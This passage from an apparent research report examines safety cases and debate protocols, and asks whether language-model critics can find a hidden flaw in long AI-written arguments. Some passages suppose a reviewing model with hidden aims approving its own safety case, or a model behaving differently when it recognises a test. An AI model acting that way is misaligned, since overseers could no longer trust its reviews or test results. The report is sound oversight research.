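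The tasks also have independently checkable answers, which researchers need to measure whether training works, but this makes the judge's task unlike a regulator's. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, finding a bad step didn't settle the debate, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, which might be right anyway. A regulator can reject a safety case because one necessary step is bad, but she usually can't check independently whether the system is safe.

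None of these experiments measures how often a critic finds a flaw as an argument grows to hundreds of claims. Guan and Hou considered building arguments with deliberately hidden flaws but left it for future work. They would first train an estimator that gives reliable probabilities and a prover that produces coherent sub-claims, then test both on deep argument trees where some branches are much harder to check than others.

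A simpler experiment could use arguments of 10, 100 and 1,000 claims, with all the claims about equally hard to judge. Researchers would make one claim false in half of the arguments, with no clue in its wording, and let the critic examine at most 50 claims per argument. A critic that chose claims at random would examine the false one every time in a 10-claim argument, half the time with 100 claims, and 5% of the time with 1,000. Researchers could then measure whether training improves on those figures, and use the sound arguments to measure how often the critic objects when nothing is wrong.

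## Language models as writers and reviewers of assurance arguments

In some studies, language models have written or criticised assurance arguments. Most of these arguments are short, and the scores tend to measure the quality of the text rather than whether a model can find a fatal flaw. AI companies have also begun to write safety cases for their own models, and at least one company has had its model review such an argument.

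### What AI companies disclose

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes models more complex in ways that are hard to predict. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

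*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how people check a case under the September guidelines. Another team member writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

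卜 and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* both report that OpenAI wants AI agents to help clean up its training data. Teams of its strongest models also try to break out of its sandboxes. Models therefore produce some of the evidence for a safety case, but neither article mentions a model that drafts the case or checks its reasoning. OpenAI's staff may still use models for this, since a company needn't announce that an employee drafted a section with a chatbot.

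Anthropic discloses more in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which contains about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The review comes near the end of a long argument about whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm. The argument has eight numbered claims, two of which have four sub-claims each. One of the eight is that a model is very unlikely to have unknown severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general.

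Claude can presumably help find ordinary mistakes in a safety case, such as two passages that contradict each other. Its approval is much weaker evidence about whether Claude models have hidden aims, because a model that had them would have a reason to approve the safety case. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance the reviewing model has hidden aims, and that it would approve the safety case 95% of the time if it had them and 80% of the time if it didn't. Its approval would then raise the chance of hidden aims to about 2.4%. Approval raises that chance whenever a model with hidden aims is more likely to approve than a model without them. Objections are more useful, since people can check whatever the model points to.

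Anthropic has also used reviewers other than Claude. In 2025, its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and the research organisation METR reviewed its pilot risk report, and Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews. METR also reviewed the misalignment argument of August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from the report. (Barnes ran the physics debates.) A reviewer who has only the document can find contradictions and weak inferences in it, but can't check whether the test results are right.

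OpenAI is now giving some outsiders more access than that. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes this but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised. Apollo is sending six people for four months, which is 24 person-months if they work full time. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took roughly four person-months.

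### Arguments that a model wrote

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compares assurance cases written by people with those written by GPT-4o, using cases collected from three earlier studies.

| Collection | Author | Cases | Average number of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety trees for drones | People | 39 | 28 |
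| First GSN collection | People | 2 | 12 |
| First GSN collection | GPT-4o | 32 | 16 |
| Second GSN collection | People | 5 | 24 |
| Second GSN collection | GPT-4o | 185 | 17 |

These are tiny compared with the database case, which has more than 2,000 nodes counting the reports. They still allow a comparison of two things a model has to get right, the content of the nodes and the links between them.

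Ikhwantri and Marijan paired each human-written node with the most similar available node from GPT-4o's version. They found a partner for 99% of the human nodes in the first GSN collection and 75% in the second. They then compared the links between paired nodes using an F1 score, which is 1 when the model's links match the human ones exactly and falls when the model adds or misses links. GPT-4o scored 0.18 on the first collection and 0.50 on the second. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the model captures content more reliably than structure.

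The evidence about content is weaker than it looks because the pairing, as defined, requires no minimum similarity between two nodes. If a model writes enough nodes, nearly every human node will be paired with one. In the second collection, GPT-4o's cases have on average 71% as many nodes as the human ones, which is close to the 75% of nodes that were paired. The average text similarity was also very low, at 0.04 and 0.11 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

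The low scores for links don't prove that GPT-4o argued badly either, because two competent engineers could structure the same case differently. GPT-4o also drew the links in a separate step, when Ikhwantri and Marijan prompted it to connect nodes from earlier studies that had published only the nodes' text. But if models do tend to get links wrong, reviewers should worry, because in GSN the author asserts an inference by drawing an arrow. A reader who checks the nodes one by one could find each of them reasonable and never ask whether the lower ones support the higher ones.

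Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained neural networks to recognise whether two nodes in a human-written case should be linked. Given one linked pair and one unlinked pair, the program ranked the linked pair higher about 76% of the time. Suppose a reviewer used it to search for one wrong link among 1,000 right ones, starting with the least plausible. If the wrong link looked as implausible as an unlinked pair, she could expect to check about 240 right links before reaching it, compared with 500 in a random order. A wrong link that an advocate has made plausible would probably take longer to find.

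A second program distinguished human-written cases from GPT-4o's with an F1 score of about 0.94, but the collection is very uneven, with 217 cases by GPT-4o and 46 by people. If the drone cases were in the test, the program may partly be detecting their different format, and without them only seven human cases remain. Ikhwantri and Marijan say that their programs diagnose structural patterns and don't assess quality. They suggest using the second one to flag machine-written arguments for people to inspect more closely. That would help where such arguments are rare, but if a company drafted all its safety cases with a model, the program would flag every one.

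### Models that review an argument

Engineers want help reviewing safety cases because they can be long and hard to follow. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Human reviewers first have to extract the argument from this text, and may then comment mainly on how it is presented.

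Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules that describe each criterion, how a case can violate it, and possible repairs. They wrote prompts from these rules and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with several GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1.

The models could detect and describe some problems, but they sometimes invented things or made remarks too generic to help the author. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but can't yet replace them. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may well invent less, so these results are poor evidence of how much a model could help a reviewer today.

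Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and using better models wouldn't change what the study measured. A review could score well on all three by clearly explaining nine real but minor weaknesses, yet miss a tenth that makes the conclusion false, and someone who saw only the scores wouldn't know.

The standard procedure for human reviewers has four stages: understand the argument, check that it follows the notation, check that the author has expressed it fully enough, and then criticise it. A model that could reliably do the second stage would save people a lot of tedious work. The database case would pass the first three stages easily, because its goals are clear and each has its report. The difficulty is in the fourth, where a model could correctly object that 1,000 test jobs can't rule out a rare fault, but this objection applies to all 1,024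 regions.

### Whether a defeater is any good

A critic can also produce defeaters one at a time, which gives the author something specific to answer. In 2024, Gohar and colleagues reported preliminary success doing this with a tool called CoDefeater. Since a model can produce defeaters much faster than people can examine them, later work has turned to sorting the good ones from the bad.

In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used 171 machine-written defeaters that Viger and colleagues had collected from two industrial assurance cases. One case has 317 nodes and covers a car's adaptive cruise control. The other has 506 nodes and covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own beam. Both cases are long enough to resemble real safety cases.

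Two safety experts rated each defeater on three points: what the flaw is, where it is in the argument, and why it matters. They gave 0 if an element was missing or unacceptable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable. One defeater was that the collider case relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect beam loss. They gave it 2 for "what" and "where", since it named the system and the claim, but 1 for "why", because it only assumed that the system might fail. Another was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the car's radar and machine-learning system. They gave it 0 for "where" because it didn't identify a claim.

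The experts often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance, given how often each person uses each rating. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What the experts rated | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

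The figure is negative because the two experts gave the same "why" rating to only 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, when chance would have produced about 43. The first expert gave the top mark to 55 defeaters and the second to 50, so they roughly agreed on how many gave a good reason, but not on which ones. If two specialists can't agree on which objections matter, a regulator can't simply ask one to pick the important ones from a model's list.

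Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training programs to do the rating. The programs learn from defeaters on which the experts agreed. They use the defeater's wording, whether it refers to an element of the case, and how closely its text resembles that element and the claims above it. They matched the experts' ratings with an average F1 score of 0.84. For comparison, a program that gave every collider defeater the top mark for "why" would match the first expert on 65 of 97.

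A program that scores defeaters could save time by filtering out vague complaints. Rohlinger and colleagues describe the result as objective, but the program learned from two people's ratings, so it consistently reproduces their shared judgement, which may be wrong. None of the features measures whether a defeater is true. The "completeness" measure only checks that a defeater has all its parts, so a list of defeaters could score perfectly on it and still omit the only one that mattered.

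### Hazards and flaws in reasoning

Graydon and Lehman criticised such tools in a 2025 NASA report, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, one of the report's objections is that researchers now use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions, which differ from logical flaws. A generic search for defeaters may therefore be no substitute for a safety analysis.

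In the database case, "The agent might corrupt backups when storage runs low" describes a hazard posed by the agent, which a proper hazard analysis should have found whether or not anyone wrote a safety case. "The tests covered only one agent at a time, but customers run several" describes a gap between the evidence and the claim. A model could list hundreds of hazards from its general knowledge of databases without reading the argument.

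The best reason to use a language model in a review is that it may suggest hazards the written case never mentions. For example, a model that has read thousands of accounts of database failures may well suggest the backup hazard. But the reviewer can't tell from a long list of suggestions how many hazards are still missing. In a systematic analysis, the team at least follows a procedure, such as asking how each function of the system could fail, and other people can check that the team followed it.

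The toolmakers' papers only partly answer the objection. Rohlinger and colleagues grant that manual review is still the usual way to validate defeaters, and they offer automatic rating as a remedy. But a hazard can be rated specific and reasonable without being a flaw in the argument. Yu and colleagues cite the NASA report, among other sources, to support the claim that writing and maintaining assurance cases by hand is slow and error-prone. Graydon and Lehman could accept this as a reason to want better tools without trusting the current ones.

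### Plausible objections and the flaw that matters

A model could do extremely well on the usual measures and still be no help with region 613. Suppose it writes one defeater for each region, from R1 to R1024, such as "Goal R1 may be false, because 1,000 clean jobs can't rule out a fault that appears once in 10,000". Experts would have grounds to give each defeater top marks, because each one is specific about what is wrong, where, and why. One of the 1,024 is correct, so researchers who compared the list with the true answer would report that the model had found 100% of the fatal flaws.

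The reviewer would have learned nothing about where to look. The list's usefulness to her depends on how many defeaters she has to investigate before she reaches the fatal one, which is about 512 on average if the model's order is no better than random. A useful test of critics would therefore limit the number of defeaters, or at least report the fatal one's position in the list.

Another weakness of comparing a model's output with a list of known defeaters is that this doesn't test whether the model can find flaws the experts missed, because the list contains only defeaters that somebody managed to state. A model that reproduces the list has shown that it can find what experts find, which is valuable when experts are expensive. When it proposes something that isn't on the list, somebody has to decide whether it is a discovery or a mistake, and judging by the kappa figures, the experts may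 not agree.

Investigating defeaters also takes much longer than writing them. If each of the 171 defeaters in Viger and colleagues' collection took half a day to resolve, one engineer would need 86 working days. Since a safety case's writers have to deal with every defeater, a careless critic could delay a sound case for months. A company under pressure would probably ask another model to write the answers.

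### When author and critic make the same mistakes

The same model may write a safety case's argument, the objections to it and the replies. If a gap in the model's knowledge causes it both to write a false claim and to miss the error in review, more rounds of review would make the safety case longer but do little to check the claim.

A critic's average score understates the danger, because authors correct the mistakes they notice. Suppose a model's first draft contains 100 flaws, and the model repairs the 80 it can recognise. A different critic that recognises 80% of flaws, independently of the first model, would find 16 of the remaining 20. A copy of the author might find almost none, because the author has already missed them. Yet if researchers planted 100 random errors in a finished document, both critics would score 80%.

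Researchers could measure how much two critics' mistakes overlap by giving both the same 100 planted flaws and counting those that both miss. Suppose each misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss about four. If they both miss 15, Cohen's kappa for their results is 0.69, and the second critic finds only five of the 20 flaws that the first missed. That 25% rate is a much better guide for a reviewer choosing a second critic than the critic's overall detection rate of 80%.

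Using models from several companies doesn't fully solve the problem, because training also made the wrong answers of Zhou's model more convincing to a panel of models from three developers. Those models may all tend to accept plausible-looking solutions because they learned from similar text, but the experiment doesn't show how often two critics would miss the same flaws in an assurance argument.

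A critic can be useful even if it shares the author's training. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, the same model wrote the solutions and criticised them, and the critic often helped. Checking a finished step can be easier than producing it, and a model told to find faults may notice something it missed while writing. Neither team used critics from another developer, so we can't tell from their results whether an outside critic would have caught more.

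A critic from the author's model family is also useful because it is more likely to share the author's knowledge, as prover–estimator debate requires. A critic from another developer is more likely to have different blind spots, but it may be weaker or lack knowledge that the author used. A regulator who can afford two critics should probably use one of each and measure how many planted flaws each finds that the other misses.

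## Ways of writing a case that make a hidden flaw easier to catch

A regulator can look for better critics, but she can also refuse any case that isn't written in a way critics can check. Barnes and Christiano similarly suggested in 2020 that supervising AI systems on important decisions might require a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, but they didn't know what that class was. Debate research and older assurance practice suggest six rules that might help define it. The evidence for these rules comes from mathematics, physics puzzles and conventional engineering, so applying them to long AI-written safety cases again relies on analogy.

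### Small claims and a limit on length

The first rule is that the author must break every claim down until a reviewer can check each leaf directly, while keeping the whole case within a fixed number of leaves. Without the limit, one false leaf could go unnoticed among thousands. The breakdown requirement stops an author from meeting the limit with a few leaves that are too broad to check directly, such as "The agent passed its safety tests".

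The limit should depend on how much the reviewer can read. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took roughly four person-months, or about 640 working hours. The database case has 1,024 reports, each covering 1,000 jobs. At one minute per job, a reviewer would need about 17,000 hours, or about 27 times as long.

A reviewer who checks every leaf will miss a false one only if she misjudges it, however long the case is. But she can also misjudge true leaves. If she wrongly rejects 1% of them, a sound case with 200 leaves has only a 13% chance of getting through without a false alarm, so she needs a second round to examine her objections.

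Habli and colleagues note that safety engineers expect more detail in the argument and evidence as a system becomes more critical, novel and uncertain. A strict length limit would therefore exclude some sound cases for the systems that worry regulators most. An author could also get around the limit by dividing a long case into several short ones, so the regulator would have to apply it to the combined length of all the cases that support a single decision.

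Because assurance cases are often very large, Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" explaining to users why a system is safe and how to use it safely. This helps someone deploying the system, but the evaluator still has to check the long argument before summarising it.

### Steps that a machine can check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to prove all mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, even if there are thousands. Prover–estimator debate would then handle the fuzzier sub-claims. They hope that all relevant problems divide neatly into those that depend precisely on each sub-claim, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, but they call this hope optimistic.

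Requiring proof would stop the argument about RSA-2048. The advocate would have to prove both of its claims about where no factor lies, and it can't because one of them is false. The critic doesn't need to know which. But the requirement may seriously hinder an honest author, because it can have good reasons to believe a mathematical claim that it can't prove.

Checking only the steps between claims is much less effective. In Barnes and Christiano's example in formal logic, a proof checker would accept every step from the four leaves to the false statement F, because the error is in one of the leaves. Machine checking stops an author from drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, but the author can still assert a false implication as a premise.

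Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formal logic would fix the mistakes people make in practice. He gives a short program with three premises: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and if a kind of thing is next to something, so is each example of it. The program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The computer doesn't catch the mistake because it treats both meanings of "bank" as the same symbol, though a person would notice the difference at once.

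Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed some kind of formal assurance argument. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify greater confidence, but none gave substantial evidence for it. He also reexamined the flaws that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three real safety cases. Of the 45 flaws he counted, 16 were reasons that didn't suit the claim, ten were ambiguous uses of language, and none was strictly an error of logical form.

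Rewording an uncertain step to make it certain doesn't help either. Graydon gives an example with two premises, that engineers looked for hazards adequately and that they dealt with every hazard they found. The conclusion is that they have dealt with all the hazards, which could be false if they missed one. Changing the first premise to "The engineers found every hazard" makes the argument deductive, but the same doubt now applies to that premise.

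Rushby, whose proposals Graydon discusses, hoped that machine checking would free experts to examine the parts of a case that need judgement. Graydon thinks showing them only those parts would be a mistake. A claim about how long a program takes to run might assume that nothing interrupts the program, and a reviewer can tell that this assumption is a problem only by looking at how the argument uses the claim. Formal notation would also exclude some managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who can't read it.

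Graydon is right that a valid proof doesn't make a safety claim true. His evidence about which errors occur is less decisive for AI-written cases, because it comes from three arguments that people wrote. A model could produce thousands of steps, more than people could check by hand. Models could also translate the sentences into logic, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to help greatly. Someone would then have to check that each formula means the same as the sentence it replaces.

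*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses a case from four perspectives: its logical soundness, the probability that it is right, the search for defeaters, and the remaining risks. In Assurance 2.0, authors write claims in ordinary language but build the argument from a handful of standard steps, and they generally have to make each step deductive. If the sub-claims don't guarantee the claim above them, the author has to state what is missing in a side-claim. In a later report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby say that the conditions in side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt.

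Assurance 2.0 also separates what someone measured from what the author wants to conclude. For region 613, the measured claim is "1,000 test jobs exposed no records", and the useful claim is "The agent is free of catastrophic behaviour in this region". To deduce the second from the first, the author needs a side-claim such as "1,000 jobs would reveal any fault in this region". Nobody has grounds for believing that about any region, so a reviewer could reject the case, but she would be no closer to finding the faulty region. In Goal Structuring Notation, the author could have linked the two claims with an arrow and left the side-claim unstated.

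### Independent lines of argument

An author can also support the top claim in two separate ways, so that one false leaf doesn't defeat the whole case. This is why redundant arguments have a lower ρ than conjunctive ones. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power plant used such a "two-legged" argument for the software in its main protection system, according to *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004).

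A safety case can support the same claim with two separate arguments, called legs. One leg might be a proof that a program matches its specification and the other a set of test results, or one might be long and detailed and the other deliberately simple. Sometimes only the people differ, as when two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if, for example, each alone gives 90% confidence in a claim and together they give 99%. They think such independence is unlikely in practice.

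Their example shows why a safety case might need a second leg. Suppose testers make 4,603 demands on a protection system and it handles all of them. If the tests represent real use, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the tests don't represent real use. If the claim is false whenever they don't, the doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can reduce the doubt that comes from limited testing, but not the doubt about whether the tests represent real use, so the total can't fall below 1%. A second leg can reduce it further only if it doesn't also assume that the tests represent real use.

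A second leg can lower confidence even when its result is favorable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer thinks a system is 70% likely to be safe. Two test campaigns use the same monitoring software, which has a 10% chance of being broken and never raising an alarm. If the software works, each campaign has a 50% chance of passing without an alarm if the system is safe and a 5% chance if it is unsafe. After one pass, the reviewer should be about 90% confident that the system is safe. After a second, she should be only about 88% confident, because two passes in a row make it more likely that the monitor is broken.

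Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though physicists all over the world check each other's work. An AI system that writes both legs of a safety case is less diverse than the world's physicists, and may build the same false belief into both legs.

However, Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that two dependent legs could in theory give more confidence than two independent ones, because an author who knows the weaknesses of the first leg can design the second to avoid them.

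Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare the informal reasoning behind multi-legged arguments to the reasoning for running several versions of a program. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that different versions of a component probably make a system much safer without making people much more confident in its assurance, because it is hard to say how much they help. They think a "guard", a simple, thoroughly checked program that monitors a more complicated one, can improve both safety and confidence. A guard works well if checking a result is easier than producing it.

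In the database case, a guard could inspect everything the agent sends out and block private records. The developer could then argue that the agent and guard together are safe even if one of the regional goals is false. A model could draft this second argument in minutes, but engineers would still have to collect evidence about the guard, which could take a lot of work. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of code on a Paris railway took 100 person-years.

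### Definitions that stay fixed

An author can also hide a false inference by using a word in different senses in different branches, as happens with "bank" in Graydon's program. To prevent this, a regulator could require the author to define each important term once and use it only in that sense. The regulator could then question the author about those definitions, using the cross-examination method that debate researchers devised.

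If an AI wrote the safety case, a reviewer could show one saved copy of the AI only the top claim and another only the goal for region 613, then ask both whether corrupting a backup is "catastrophic behaviour". If the copies disagree, the term is ambiguous.

Consistent answers can still rest on a bad definition. In the database case, every copy could correctly cite context C1 and reply that corrupted backups don't count. Barnes and Christiano used a "question-definer" in their physics debates, a person who explained what a question meant without seeing the debate or knowing the answer. A regulator could ask a database engineer who hasn't read the safety case what customers would consider catastrophic, and might learn of the missing backup hazard.

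Barnes and Christiano also dealt with arguments in which each claim is correct but the overall impression is misleading. They let debaters dispute which answer was better given everything both sides had said in that round. The equivalent in a safety case would be letting a critic challenge a conclusion while accepting all the claims below it.

The main drawback of fixed definitions is the time they take, because whenever the author changes one, someone has to recheck every claim that uses it. The rule also doesn't help reviewers catch R613, which is false but means what it appears to mean.

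### Claims that the author can answer

Barnes and Christiano's recipe depends on sub-claims whose truth neither side knows. The most direct countermeasure is to ban such sub-claims by requiring the author to show that it can tell whether each sub-claim in its argument is true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a condition of this kind in their theorem about prover–estimator debate. The honest prover's argument must be "provable" by a class of AI systems, which means that a single system in that class correctly answers every question in the argument, from the leaves to the top claim, for all but a small share of the problems it faces. They say that such a system "knows" the answer in some sense. The protocol doesn't separately test whether an argument is provable, so a regulator who made this a drafting rule would need a test.

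The reviewer could have the system damaged on purpose. For the database case, engineers could make a copy of the agent that exposes records once in 10,000 jobs in one randomly chosen region. They would repeat the 1,000 tests there, add the new report to the 1,023 existing ones, and ask a fresh copy of the author which region is faulty. About 90% of the time the new report would show no failures, so the author could only guess. After a few attempts, the reviewer would know that the author couldn't have noticed such a fault in any region.

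An author needs more trials to pass this test than to fail it. One that caught 90% of planted faults would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so 29 successes out of 29 are reasonable evidence of a detection rate above 90%. Showing a rate above 99% by the same standard would take 299 successes out of 299. At 1,000 jobs per trial, even that would require less than a third of the testing the company has already done.

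*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposed a similar test for mathematical debates, which works only where a critic can invent a problem with a known answer. This is easier for engineers, who can usually break a copy of a machine in a known way. But they can plant only the kinds of faults they think of, which may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones. A model that recognised the test might also work harder on it than on the real case.

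The rule could also exclude sound arguments. An author that relies on experience it can't explain could pass only by finding planted faults, so it would have no way to satisfy the rule where nobody can plant realistic ones, for instance in a claim about how society will react to a new model.

### Training authors to be checkable

The other rules rely on the regulator to reject badly written arguments. A developer could instead train the author to write arguments that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this in *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small "verifier" model to recognise correct solutions to grade-school maths problems. They also trained a larger "prover" model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and, in another role, wrong ones that would fool it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues group this work with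 other machine-learning adaptations of interactive proofs, in which a prover has to convince a verifier.

The verifier in this game learns from the right answers, so the prover can't exploit any one of the verifier's weaknesses for long. Later experiments suggest that having the right answers matters a great deal. Without them, Zhou's model became more convincing but no more accurate, and writing in short numbered steps didn't stop Kenton and colleagues' advocate from exploiting its judge.

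Nobody has a large collection of safety cases with known verdicts to train on. A developer could train the model that writes the case on mathematics and hope that clear writing carries over, or train it on small safety cases with planted flaws. Either might reduce vague claims and missing steps. But training for clarity rewards a model for making its reasoning visible, and in an obfuscated argument the model can't identify where its reasoning fails. The goal for region 613, for example, is already stated clearly, so this training would do little to improve it.

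### The six rules applied to the database case

The table applies each rule to the 1,024-region case without the customers' count, so nobody knows anything is wrong. The ratings are this report's own, and no published study has compared the rules in this way.

| Rule | Effect on the flaw in region 613 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims within a size limit | Rejection only | A million job records exceed any practical limit, and the records from region 613 are clean |
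| Machine-checked steps between goals | Neither | The regional goals do imply G1 if assumption A1 holds |
| Deductive steps from the evidence, as in Assurance 2.0 | Rejection only | The necessary side-claim has no support in any region |
| A second leg based on a count of exposures | Rejection only, if the fault appears | The count contradicts G1 but doesn't identify a region |
| A second leg based on a guard that records what it blocks | Exposure, if the fault appears | The record shows the conditions in which the agent failed |
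| Fixed definitions and cross-examination | Neither | R613 is precise and every copy of the author would interpret it in the same way |
| Claims that the author can answer | Rejection only | The author would miss about 90% of similar planted faults |
| Training for checkability | Neither | The false goal is already easy to read, and the author doesn't know that it is false |

In a trial of 10 million real jobs, the count and the guard would both miss the fault 38% of the time. The guard is the better choice because it would also prevent the exposure if it recognised the records as private.

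Machine checking would do better if the author had left out one combination of the ten answers. A computer would find the gap immediately, whereas a person reading 1,023 similar goals might miss it.

A developer can still learn what to do next from the rules that lead only to rejection. The testers would need to run about 30,000 jobs in every region, or 31 million in total, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 jobs. That is thirty times as many as they ran, but it would probably expose the fault in region 613 without harming a customer. They would need 100 times as many jobs as that to find a fault that appears once in a million, and a developer might do better to build the guard.
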